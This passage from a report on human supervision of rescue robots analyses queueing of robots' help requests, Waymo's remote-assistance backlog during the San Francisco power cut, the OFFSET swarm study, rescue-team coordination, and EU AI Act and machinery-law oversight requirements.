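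Switching between robots also takes time. If she needs 15 seconds to catch up with a robot before helping it, each robot takes 45 seconds of her attention and the fan-out drops to five. The more robots she has, the longer she is away from each one, so she loses track of more and needs longer to catch up. Interaction time therefore grows with the number of robots, although the formula treats it as fixed.

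The formula also assumes that robots need the supervisor one at a time, but two may get stuck within ten seconds of each other. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, argue that a set of measures for a human-robot team should identify the limitations of the team's agents. The formula's two average times can't do that alone, because they don't show how long a robot waits when several need help at once.

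### A queue of requests

Suppose twenty robots each ask for help once every ten minutes, which makes two requests a minute. The supervisor needs an average of 24 seconds for each, so she can clear 2.5 a minute. This looks comfortable, since she is free for a fifth of her time. But under the standard assumptions for random arrivals, the average wait before she starts on a request is

*requests per minute / (clearing rate × (clearing rate − requests per minute))*

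or 2 / (2.5 × 0.5) = 1.6 minutes. Requests arrive in clusters, and she can't save up the quiet moments between them for later.

| Robots | Requests per minute | Time she is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 40% | 16 seconds |
| 15 | 1.5 | 60% | 36 seconds |
| 20 | 2.0 | 80% | 1.6 minutes |
| 24 | 2.4 | 96% | 9.6 minutes |
| 25 | 2.5 | 100% | grows without limit |

With the same figures, the fan-out formula gives 25 robots, which is the size at which the queue becomes unmanageable, so a team has to stay well below it. Increasing a team from 20 robots to 24 makes the average wait six times as long.

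The calculation assumes that requests are independent, that the time she needs varies a lot from one to the next, and that a robot keeps working and may send another request while it waits. If each robot instead stops until it gets an answer, it sends fewer requests. The average wait with twenty robots then drops to about 0.7 minutes, but the robots do nothing while they wait. Filtering the messages can put a report of a survivor ahead of a notice that a robot has finished moving, but it doesn't help when every request needs an answer.

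### One cause, many requests

Suppose requests double to four a minute. The supervisor still clears 2.5 a minute, so the queue grows by 1.5 a minute. After ten minutes, 15 requests are waiting and a new one will wait six minutes. If robots stop while they wait, the queue can't exceed twenty, but on average seven or eight robots stand idle.

An average over many missions can hide this danger. If twenty robots fail independently, the chance of ten or more requests in a given minute is about 1 in 21,000. But if a second collapse fills the tunnel with dust, every lidar may detect false obstacles at once, and twenty requests in a minute are then as likely as the collapse itself. The last robot in the queue would wait more than seven minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, this burst would raise the average only from 2 requests a minute to 2.04, so a team that planned its staffing from the average wouldn't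 notice it.

The length of the queue also affects when a robot should ask for help. A minor question takes half a minute of the supervisor's time when the queue is empty, but when 15 requests are waiting, it can also delay every robot that asks later. A robot that ignores the queue will ask too often in the same conditions that lead other robots to ask.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of the stopped cars and reports that the power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point.

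Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. The slow responses added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Waymo paused the service in the area, had cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

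Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. They failed to scale because the whole fleet ran into the same problem at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can act more decisively at dark traffic lights. This reduces the number of requests, which is probably better than keeping enough staff on duty all year to handle a surge like that Saturday's. However, it only works if someone has anticipated the cause, so the next shared problem may need a different fix.

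Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two are hard to separate here because the software determined when the cars requested help, and managers determined how many people were available to respond.

The order in which operators answered requests also mattered. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Answering requests in order of arrival could work equally badly in a tunnel, where a single stuck robot can block all those behind it.

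Waymo's account leaves out the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number of people on duty, so readers can't work out from it how much extra staff would have helped. Cummings said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode highlighted the need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote assistance.

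### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, but it is not a fan-out of 43, because the agents don't monitor the cars. They answer requests from any car, usually within seconds, and wait in a pool between requests. Some of the 70 also belong to a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, and the 3,000 cars may not all be on the road at once.

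The number of rides is a better guide to the agents' workload. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour that an agent is on duty. If every ride led to one 30-second request, an agent would be busy for 17 minutes of each hour. If every ride led to four, the requests would take 68 minutes, and there wouldn't be enough agents. The actual number of requests per ride is unknown. US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all of them refused to say.

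In the same exchange of letters, Waymo also declined to give Markey its ratio of operators to vehicles, calling it confidential. It said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. If so, most requests leave the queue without an agent's help on an ordinary day, but evidently too few did during the power cut.

Pooling supervisors helps explain how so few people can serve so many cars. Suppose ten supervisors share one queue of requests from 200 robots. Each supervisor still has twenty robots on average and is still busy 80% of the time, but the average wait drops from 96 seconds to about 5, because a request has to wait only when all ten are busy. However, whoever answers knows nothing about what the robot has been doing. That matters little for a question such as whether a traffic light is out, but a good deal for a robot that has already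 tried three ways out of a hole. A pool also gives no protection when a single cause makes many robots need help at once. If all 200 robots double their requests, the queue grows by 15 requests a minute.

Other companies described ways to limit the damage when nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck that gets no reply would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. The tunnel supervisor could similarly keep a robot at the entrance until her queue gets shorter. Stopping is a weaker safeguard for robots already inside, as the San Francisco cars showed.

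A quick answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. This one case doesn't show that the agent was rushing, but it does show the need to measure the accuracy of agents' answers as well as the length of the queue.

### One commander and a hundred robots

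The best-known claim about large teams comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms for military operations in towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied two commanders who took turns supervising a swarm of small wheeled robots and drones at the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

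The commander wore a virtual reality headset and stood over a 3D model of the town. The commander started a mission plan the team had written beforehand, then added commands such as "survey this building". Software usually chose which robots would go, and each robot planned its own route. Drones with low batteries could arrange their own replacements. Robots that blocked one another at launch first tried to clear the blockage themselves, and the commander could nudge them if that failed.

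When one command can direct many robots, fan-out counts groups rather than individual robots. If a 30-second command keeps ten robots busy for 180 seconds, the formula gives seven groups, or 70 robots. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that large teams depend on robots that recover from unexpected events by themselves, so that nobody has to interact with each one even every ten minutes. The commanders lost the advantage of group commands when they had to pick individual robots. One said that they were then "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything else.

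To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these into a score, and 60 or more counted as overload. Of the 12,181 scores, 377 (3.1%) reached that level. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total.) The longest overload lasted four and a quarter minutes.

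These scores are rough estimates. An eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so the researchers used average visual workload values from a model of another task, supervising a single aircraft. The commander's work was mostly visual, and constant averages can't show when visual workload peaked. The noise meter also kept failing, and speech data were missing for some shifts. Stress seems to have raised the scores for physical effort, so the errors don't all make workload look too low.

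Still, the scores for individual shifts suggest that the number of robots was not the most important factor. The same commander worked both shifts in the first two rows below.

| Shift | Robots available | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | about 90 real, up to 118 simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 7.7% |

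Part of the difference between the first two may come from the missing speech data on 11 November. On 16 November, important visitors were watching, and the other commander stepped in early to clear blockages that the robots would normally have had time to resolve. More than half of that shift's overload scores came in the 35 minutes before the visitors left. The longest overload came the next day, during a network fault, when almost nothing was flying. Problems and pressure seem to have tired the commanders more than the number of robots did.

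The claim that one person supervised a hundred robots needs qualifying. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. In shifts with one commander, the number of robots deployed passed 100 only when simulated vehicles, which can't crash or get blocked, are included. Both commanders worked together to supervise the largest team of real robots, which had 140 at the launch site.

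Many other people helped by swapping batteries, watching for safety in the field, running the software that passed on commands, and telling the commander what to do next. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its staff into five roles. Its commander set the plan, and a separate operator gave the swarm its orders.

The robots' task was also unusually easy to report on, because printed tags stood in for people, bombs and clues. Software could read a tag and put the right icon on the commander's map, so nobody had to interpret unclear images. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload. They also didn't compare the results with those of a smaller swarm, so the study shows that a trained person can keep such a team going, but not that the extra robots helped.

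### Two people and one robot

Robin Murphy's rescue research suggests a very different ratio of people to robots. *Up from the Rubble* draws on three disasters, including the attack on the World Trade Center, and nine realistic field exercises. It reports that two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than the single operator that most robotics research assumed. The exact figure deserves some caution because it doesn't show how many searches it is based on. But the paper offers a plausible explanation, which is that the main bottleneck was building situation awareness rather than getting the robot to navigate by itself.

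The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. The OFFSET commander told robots where to go, and software recognised what they found. A rescue operator has to understand a confined, dusty space through one camera near the ground, often while also driving. A second person can study the picture while the first steers, and the two can discuss what they see. *Up from the Rubble* found that team members used shared pictures to build a common understanding of the situation.

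The studies also measured different outcomes. Adams and colleagues estimated how hard the commander was working, while Murphy's figure is about finding victims. An operator with a normal workload can still miss a victim.

Fan-out can't represent Murphy's finding because the formula never gives less than one robot per person, so it can't describe a robot that needs two people. Even if a robot's camera picture needs constant attention, which makes its neglect time zero, the formula gives one robot per person. Detectors have improved a lot since these rescues and can now screen many pictures before a person sees them, which may have reduced the benefit of a second operator. However, they are least reliable where a body is half buried or covered in dust.

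The right ratio can therefore change within a single mission. While the tunnel robots explore open passages, one supervisor may be enough for all three, or for many more. When one robot reaches the minibus and its camera shows something under a seat, a second person looking at the picture may be more useful than a fourth robot. The other two robots have to work unsupervised for those few minutes, so their neglect time matters most then.

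## Fitting robots into a rescue team

After two people agree that a picture from the minibus shows an arm under a seat, someone still has to free the survivor. The supervisor has to report the finding to the incident commander, who is in charge of the whole emergency and has to decide whether to send in a crew.

### From a picture to a crew

The report can lose information at each step. The supervisor has a picture and a map position that may be several metres out. She also knows the picture is 20 minutes old, because the robot took it while out of radio range. Over the radio, this becomes "possible survivor in the minibus, eastern tube". The commander, who is also worrying about the roof, tells the crew leader "one casualty, eastern tube". The crew now doesn't know that the sighting is uncertain or that the picture is old. If they find only a coat, they have to tell the supervisor, or the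 robots' shared map will keep showing a survivor there.

Each step also involves a different decision. The supervisor judges whether the picture shows a person, and the commander judges whether a rescue is worth the risk to the crew. The crew leader can still turn back, for example at a cracked beam. Authority becomes unclear when someone skips a step, such as when the supervisor radios the crew directly or the commander sends away a robot the crew is using as a radio relay.

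Researchers from NIFTi, the European project behind the combined display, saw this kind of confusion in a joint exercise with firefighters in July 2011. Teams of firefighters and researchers explored several sites, including a multi-storey building that was supposedly on fire. They drove the robots by remote control, so the exercise tested teamwork rather than the robots' autonomy. Kruijff and colleagues report that loosely defined roles did little harm while things were calm. Under stress, the radio became overloaded, people got orders from several others at once, and each knew less about what was happening elsewhere. In the most effective teams, the mission commander always took the lead.

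Two safety directors stood near the robots and had the best view of the surroundings, but the rules let them describe what they saw only if a robot was about to be damaged. That restriction made sense in a test of remote operation. At a real tunnel, anyone standing beside a robot should be free to report what the camera doesn't show.

In Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues' *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, Robin Murphy calls a single computer system for everyone unrealistic in large disasters, because several agencies respond with systems that don't necessarily communicate with each other. A survivor report therefore has to make sense to someone who can't open the supervisor's map.

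### What search professionals need

Few researchers have asked searchers how a fleet of robots would fit into their work. For *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups of about 90 minutes with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia. The officers ranged from detectives to people who had commanded searches. To respect police confidentiality, the researchers took written notes instead of recording the sessions. Among other things, they asked the officers how they would use three ground robots to find a missing person in a residential area.

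The people rescue teams search for are usually lost rather than trapped, and may keep walking. Officers first consider who the person is, because someone with dementia may hide in a backyard or follow a sidewalk, and children often head for water. Commanders divide the map into zones and revise the plan as teams report back.

The officers described four main problems. They rarely have enough people to search several areas at once, and commanders struggle to keep everyone informed while the plan changes. Standard profiles often don't fit the missing person, so commanders improvise much of the planning. Searchers also get tired and become more likely to miss something, and they may have to search a street again because the person could have moved there since.

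Zhou and colleagues conclude that robots should take on repeated sweeps and should patrol sidewalks, trails and the edges of water. Officers would still interview families, coordinate units, negotiate access and deal with the public. The robots would need to follow their routes with little supervision, because a robot that needs constant driving takes an officer away from an already understaffed search.

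The researchers may have shaped this division of work as much as the officers did. One officer said that "even small reductions in workload matter", but the paper attributes few specific wishes about robots to individuals. The officers had also just seen a presentation about robots patrolling a campus, and the discussion was hypothetical because police don't yet routinely search with such fleets. The study is therefore better evidence of the officers' problems than of which jobs they would actually give to robots.

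### What dog handlers know

Search dogs already do a job similar to the one intended for rescue robots. Mott and Williams (2023), in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, interviewed three volunteers who handle dogs in wilderness searches. One handler, called Paul in the study, told the command post at about two in the morning that he was 98% confident his dog was trailing the missing woman. The trail led in the opposite direction from the one witnesses had reported. Command didn't believe him and, citing safety, ordered him back. The woman had gone in the direction the dog was following, and she died before anyone found her.

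Paul had to explain over the radio, which he couldn't tie up for long, why his dog was reliable that night to people who didn't know how dogs track. His confidence was lost as the message was passed up the chain of command. But command may still have been right to call him back, since a commander can think the dog is probably correct and still refuse to risk a searcher on a mountain at night. Handlers are also likely to remember the times they were right, and the study includes nobody from command.

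The comparison with dogs is most useful for deciding when to take over. A good handler lets the dog lead because it can smell what he can't, and steps in for things it doesn't understand, such as lightning or a helicopter. New handlers tend to second-guess their dogs. Paul's impression, not a count, was that this caused nine out of ten failures to find someone. Handlers also know that dogs track badly on hot, dry days. The tunnel supervisor similarly needs to know the robot's limits, such as that lidar can register dust as an obstacle.

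But a handler can usually watch the dog's nose and tail, while the tunnel supervisor sees a symbol on a map. A handler also spends years getting to know a dog, whereas a software update can change a robot's behaviour overnight. Robots have one clear advantage in that they can send a photograph, so a commander who doubts the supervisor's judgement can look at the picture.

That won't help if nobody looks. Paul expected command to believe a robot without questioning it "for a second". If he is right, the tunnel team could have the opposite problem from his, and a commander could send a crew into danger because of a false alarm.

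Paul also described a federal rule against using the same dog to find living and dead people, because the dog might alert rescuers to a body in a collapsed building. A robot's report should likewise distinguish "person detected" from "signs of life detected", since the commander may accept more risk to reach someone who shows signs of life.

### Why rescuers took the controls back

NIFTi's next trial, in December 2011, used a robot that could navigate by itself. Wrecked vehicles, debris and smoke filled a 25-metre stretch of a real tunnel at an Italian fire service training site in Montelibretti. The trial had seven participants, according to *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams* (Kruijff, 2012). All the operators began by using the robot's autonomy but took back control after about five metres, where the path became harder and there was more to look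 at. After that, they gave small commands such as "go left" or drove the robot by hand.

The operators rated their workload as average, but other observations showed frustration and stress. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot to Human* reports that the person driving spoke at a higher pitch and that members of some teams interfered with one another's radio messages. Kruijff told the magazine that the drivers should have concentrated on looking for victims.

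The article also describes a driver at the Fukushima nuclear power station, after its 2011 meltdown, who refused to use a ground robot's autonomous navigation and got the robot tangled in its own network cable. The account is second-hand, since Kruijff's paper attributes its information about Fukushima to a personal communication from Satoshi Tadokoro, a Japanese rescue-robotics researcher. It also doesn't show that autonomy would have done better, because a planner that didn't account for the cable could have tangled the robot too.

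### Distrust or caution?

Perhaps these operators distrusted the robots without good reason. CSIRO's experts had some of the same trouble in their field missions, where they were surprised by how well the robots did alone. Driving the robots by hand at Fukushima also seems to have caused a problem.

The firefighters in Montelibretti had better reason to be cautious. They tried the robot's autonomy first and stopped using it when the terrain became difficult. The robot had too often failed to complete an action, or abandoned it partway, without giving adequate feedback. Kruijff and colleagues named slow or failing navigation and lack of trust as possible causes of the change, but had not yet separated the two.

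The two causes are hard to separate because poor feedback leads supervisors to extend justified caution to situations that don't need it. If a robot stops without showing why, the supervisor can't tell whether it has reached a real limit or will recover in a few seconds. Given what she knows, taking over is sensible, even where the software would have managed without her.

Rescuers' opinions also changed when the robots improved. *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response* (Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2014) quotes Dortmund's fire chief, who was asked in January 2011 whether such robots would ever play a role in disasters. He answered, "No ... At least not in my lifetime." That August, after a much better exercise, he said that the first deployment was now in the "foreseeable future". In 2012, the project's robots helped inspect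 a church and a cathedral after an earthquake in northern Italy, and local rescuers who had been sceptical came to rely on them. These are the developers' own accounts, but opinions changed so quickly that the scepticism was probably not a fixed prejudice.

The experts whom Delmerico and colleagues interviewed in 2018 were similarly cautious. Emanuele Gissi, an Italian fire chief, preferred the simplest technology that was good enough, and said that ground robots hadn't proved reliable enough for extensive use. He and Murphy wanted thoroughly tested equipment, at level 8 or 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. But Robbert Heinecke, a fire service team leader in Rotterdam, preferred semi-autonomous robots to fully manual ones, as long as a human stayed in the loop. Ground robots have improved since then, so the caution that was right in 2018 may be excessive for some of them now.

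On this evidence, reasonable caution explains more of what happened in the tunnel trial than unjustified distrust does. Distrust is a better explanation when operators keep taking over from robots that have already done well on similar terrain.

### Roles and records across shifts

Kruijff proposed writing down a role for every team member, including each robot. A robot's role would state what it may do alone, whose orders it accepts and who must be told when it fails. For example, a tunnel robot might choose its own route but accept a new destination only from the supervisor. If it lost track of its position, the warning would go to the supervisor and to any crew following its map. Kruijff presented this as an outline rather than a finished model.

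TRADR, a later European project with some of the same partners, worked on disasters that last longer than one shift. Its robots made several trips, or sorties, into the site of an industrial accident, and a shared database kept the findings and tasks for the next team. *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)* (Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues, 2018) describes tests with firefighters in Rotterdam in 2017. The hard part was getting people to update the record. The team entered only 23% of its tasks and status changes by hand in one sortie and 56% in another.

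The firefighters valued an accurate task list, but updating it took too much attention away from their work. They also saw little need to update it, because the team was small and the leader gave out one task at a time. That is reasonable for the people on shift, but a poor record causes problems for the next shift, who didn't hear the orders.

TRADR's software was supposed to fill in the list by following the radio conversation and the robots' data. But the speech processing worked poorly, partly because it had little training data and the firefighters were improvising in English, which they didn't speak fluently. The rules for detecting when a task started and stopped never triggered. After analyzing the data, the researchers estimated that the software would have caught 73% of the tasks and changes in the first sortie and 88% in the second. Those figures are probably optimistic, given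 the problems with speech processing during the missions.

Users also noticed that the screen didn't show which robots had lost their connection. A team leader could have assigned a search to one of them, so the researchers labelled each robot as online or offline.

Teams could also set *working agreements*, explicit rules about things like when a robot should notify someone. The firefighters found such rules important, but their team leaders wanted different ones. Some of the rules depended on how busy a person was. In the tests, a human observer judged this and entered it into the system, but few rescue teams could spare someone to do that.

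By the end of the project, the robots and their operators had become a more separate unit that gathered information for the other responders. They worked this way after the 2016 earthquake in Amatrice, Italy, where they mapped two partly collapsed churches. According to Delmerico and colleagues, the maps took tens of minutes to make, which was fast enough to assess damage but not to rescue people. A separate unit makes it clearer who directs the robots, but it also adds another handover, and Paul's finding was lost during a handover.

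### Training

Paul had seen drones work so well in demonstrations that people trusted them at once. After about five disappointing searches, he said, the same people would decide never to use one again. Mott and Williams therefore recommend hands-on exercises instead of demonstrations. Dog handlers use *double-blind* searches, in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the missing person is. Double-blind searches with robots would keep an instructor from hinting at the location and give the supervisor practice at deciding when to trust the robot.

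The CSIRO operators suggested showing new colleagues recordings of robots working unsupervised. Recordings of successes alone could create the same false confidence as a demonstration, so the training should also include failed runs.

Paul thought everyone would have more confidence in a robot if a member of the team operated it rather than a stranger. Having a team member operate it is difficult for a service that rarely uses robots. Simple robots make this easier, and in Japan any member of a fire brigade can use more than half of the robot platforms in service, according to Delmerico and colleagues.

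### What robots did in 2025 and 2026

Recent reports describe robots in real emergencies mostly as remotely operated tools. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the robots' greatest value to the Los Angeles fire department is keeping crews out of places they might not survive. Baker's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) includes spraying water and clearing debris among the robots' jobs. UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* reports that Ukrainian rescuers also use robots to fight fires and clear rubble after Russian strikes. These jobs don't require a robot to decide where survivors might be.

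Robots that do more of the searching appear mainly in tests.

| Event | What the robot did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security assessment in El Paso, Texas | Carried cameras and an arm on a four-legged body | Moved it remotely and observed conditions |
| Carnegie Mellon University demonstration | Looked for casualties, tested the air and assessed injuries | Medics would enter after the robot, using what it had found |
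| High-rise firefighting drill, 2025 | Scouted through smoke, searched for victims and detected gas | Received the robots' data at a command post, if the maker's usual set-up applied |

The Carnegie Mellon entry comes from CBS News' *Pittsburgh researchers developing lifesaving robot "dogs"*. The drill comes from a press release by the robot maker DEEP Robotics (2026), which has an interest in presenting the drill well.

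None of these three cases was an actual rescue. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes the El Paso event as an assessment of commercially available equipment. The claim that Carnegie Mellon's robot sped up the search comes from one of the university's own researchers and is about a simulation. No public account from these two years seems to document a robot deciding on its own where to search for survivors in a real collapse.

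Dogs still do that work. Search dogs helped crews for days after a building collapsed in Brooklyn in November 2026, according to Firehouse's *Cries for Help Kept Rescuers Digging at Brooklyn Building Collapse Site* (2026). Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that her team first assumed its robots would all be autonomous, but that one of its biggest findings was that operations have to be cooperative.

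### Design requirements

| Requirement | Finding that supports it |
|---|---|
| Keep the picture, its age and the possible position error attached to a survivor report until it reaches the crew | Paul couldn't convey his evidence in a short radio call |
| Name one person who directs each robot and one who decides whether a crew enters | Stressed teams in the 2011 exercise got orders from several people |
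| Send a reason whenever a robot stops or abandons a task | Operators in Montelibretti took over after failures without adequate feedback |
| Mark robots that are out of contact | TRADR's screen didn't distinguish them from working ones |
| Let a commander order a repeat search with one action on the map | The Virginia officers were short of people and had to search areas again |
| Train on searches in which nobody present knows the answer | Dog handlers learn from these when to trust the dog |

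The first four have the strongest support because they respond to problems that people encountered in missions or exercises. The repeat search is based on a discussion of robots that the officers had never used.

Record-keeping is harder. Police commanders may have to justify a search afterwards, so Zhou and colleagues want the system to log each change of plan, the evidence behind it and who approved it. TRADR's firefighters could not spare the attention to keep such a log. The software could instead build most of it from things people do anyway, such as opening a picture or confirming a report. It should mark anything it only inferred, because the firefighters warned that mistakes in a task list could cause confusion at a critical moment.

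## What the law requires of human oversight

A log of who approved each decision is also evidence after an accident, when investigators ask whether the supervisor could have prevented it. Two European laws are relevant to that question, though neither is an exact fit for the tunnel robots. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. Machinery law covers remote supervision of machines that move by themselves.

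### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The *provider*, here the robot maker, must supply the system to the *deployer*, here the rescue service, in a form that lets the supervisor do five things.

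| What the supervisor must be able to do | Example in the tunnel |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | She knows that dust can look like an obstacle, and can detect drift |
| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on a system's output (automation bias) | She examines the forty-first survivor picture as carefully as the first |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "90%" is the chance of a survivor or only the detector's raw score |
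| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She rejects a survivor report, or withdraws one she has already passed on |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She halts a robot without leaving it across an exit |

The provider only has to enable these "as appropriate and proportionate", which is open to interpretation. For example, a stop button doesn't work while a robot is out of radio contact, so the provider might argue that an automatic retreat is the proportionate alternative. The provider can also leave some measures to the deployer, such as having a second person on duty.

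Article 14 requires a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising who someone is from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule wouldn't cover a survivor detector, which only has to find a person. The rule might cover a robot that looks for a missing child by face, though the law allows exceptions for police work. Murphy found that two operators spotted far more victims than one, which suggests that a second check would be useful for survivor pictures too.

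### Would the tunnel robots count as high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of how people use it or because of the product it is part of. The listed uses fall into areas that include critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to Mondaq. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes the listed use closest to rescue work, which includes systems that "establish priority in the dispatching of" emergency services.

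The tunnel robots don't dispatch anyone, since the incident commander decides whether a crew goes in. But the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* show that a system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. One example is software that predicts how a wildfire will develop and clearly recommends where to send staff. Software that only models how a fire might spread is outside this high-risk use. By analogy, a map of possible survivors is probably not high-risk, but a program that recommends which survivor a crew should reach first probably is. Adding that feature to the base-station software could therefore make all of Article 14 apply. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) describes its examples as non-exhaustive, so a robot maker would have to rely on this kind of analogy.

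The product route applies to AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product belongs to a category that requires third-party assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them.

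Software that detects people and brakes the robot fits this definition. A route planner that only makes the search quicker probably doesn't, because the Omnibus's introductory text excludes functions that serve only efficiency or automation. But someone could argue that a planner's failure endangers people if the robot ends up blocking their only exit.

The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, only the AI Act's own definition of "safety component" counts for this test. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, limits the term to parts that companies sell separately. Braking software usually comes with the robot and so would not meet that definition.

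Whether the second condition is met depends on how the braking works. The Machinery Regulation has an assessment category for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A braking system that triggers when lidar detects an object within a fixed distance is unlikely to belong in this category. One that uses a trained people detector might, though it is debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as "self-evolving".

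Even a robot that meets both conditions no longer comes directly under Article 14 by this route, because the Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products governed mainly by their own sector's law. The Commission must now add requirements to machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, says the effect will depend on what those requirements contain.

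| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on remote supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 for products the AI Act still covers directly, and, at the latest, the new AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | The AI Act's duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

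Article 14 was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed this because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A model on the market before the new start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A public fire service with an older program for ranking rescues could therefore have to wait until then for the protections of Article 14, unless the program has a major update sooner.

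### The supervisor in machinery law

The Machinery Regulation covers a ground robot built for a fire service but excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, so two similar search robots could face different rules. The directive that the regulation replaces was based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The regulation also defines a supervisor, who is responsible for overseeing *autonomous mobile machinery*.

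The supervisor does this through a *supervisory function*, a device for monitoring the machine remotely, though not continuously, and giving it limited orders. Where relevant, the function must give her a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require her to intervene. She can use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

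These rules would suit a vehicle in a fenced-off quarry better than a robot in a collapsed tunnel. The supervisory function covers only stopping the robot, starting it and moving it to safety, so it excludes directed autonomy, such as drawing a priority area on the map. A supervisor who takes the joystick becomes a "driver", which the Regulation defines to include someone who guides a machine by remote control. The robot must then stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time. The Regulation doesn't clearly provide for a person who sets a robot's priorities but neither drives it nor merely stops and starts it.

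The requirement for an active supervisory function could be a bigger problem. If losing radio contact makes the function inactive, every robot has to stop at the edge of radio range, but rescuers most need robots to search the ground beyond it. The maker could argue that a supervisory function isn't "relevant" to a machine meant to work out of contact, but then the robot might lack the alerts that protect people while the radio works. Read literally, the rules would even block a remote stop when the camera fails, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

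### Stopping a robot and judging its reports

A robot might drive safely but mistake a rolled-up tarpaulin for a survivor, leading its supervisor to send a crew under a weak roof. Its supervisory function could still meet every requirement of the Machinery Regulation, because the robot's movement did not create the danger. Article 14 fits this case better because it covers the supervisor's ability to interpret and reject the robot's report. The machinery rules on stopping and detecting people are more useful if the robot rolls towards a survivor.

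The two laws also give the supervisor different powers over the machine. Article 14 lets her override a system's output, but the Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous machine to keep performing its safety functions by itself even when she sends it an order. An order to start therefore shouldn't cancel a robot's protective stop, even if its detector has mistaken a cloud of dust for a person.

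A robot can satisfy both rules if its supervisor can overrule its routes and survivor reports but not its braking for people. This division seems sensible because a false stop usually causes a delay, while wrongly cancelling the braking could let the robot crush someone. The new AI requirements in machinery law will need to keep the power to overrule routes and reports separate from any power over braking, or a right to override the software could weaken this protection.

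### Limiting how many machines one person controls

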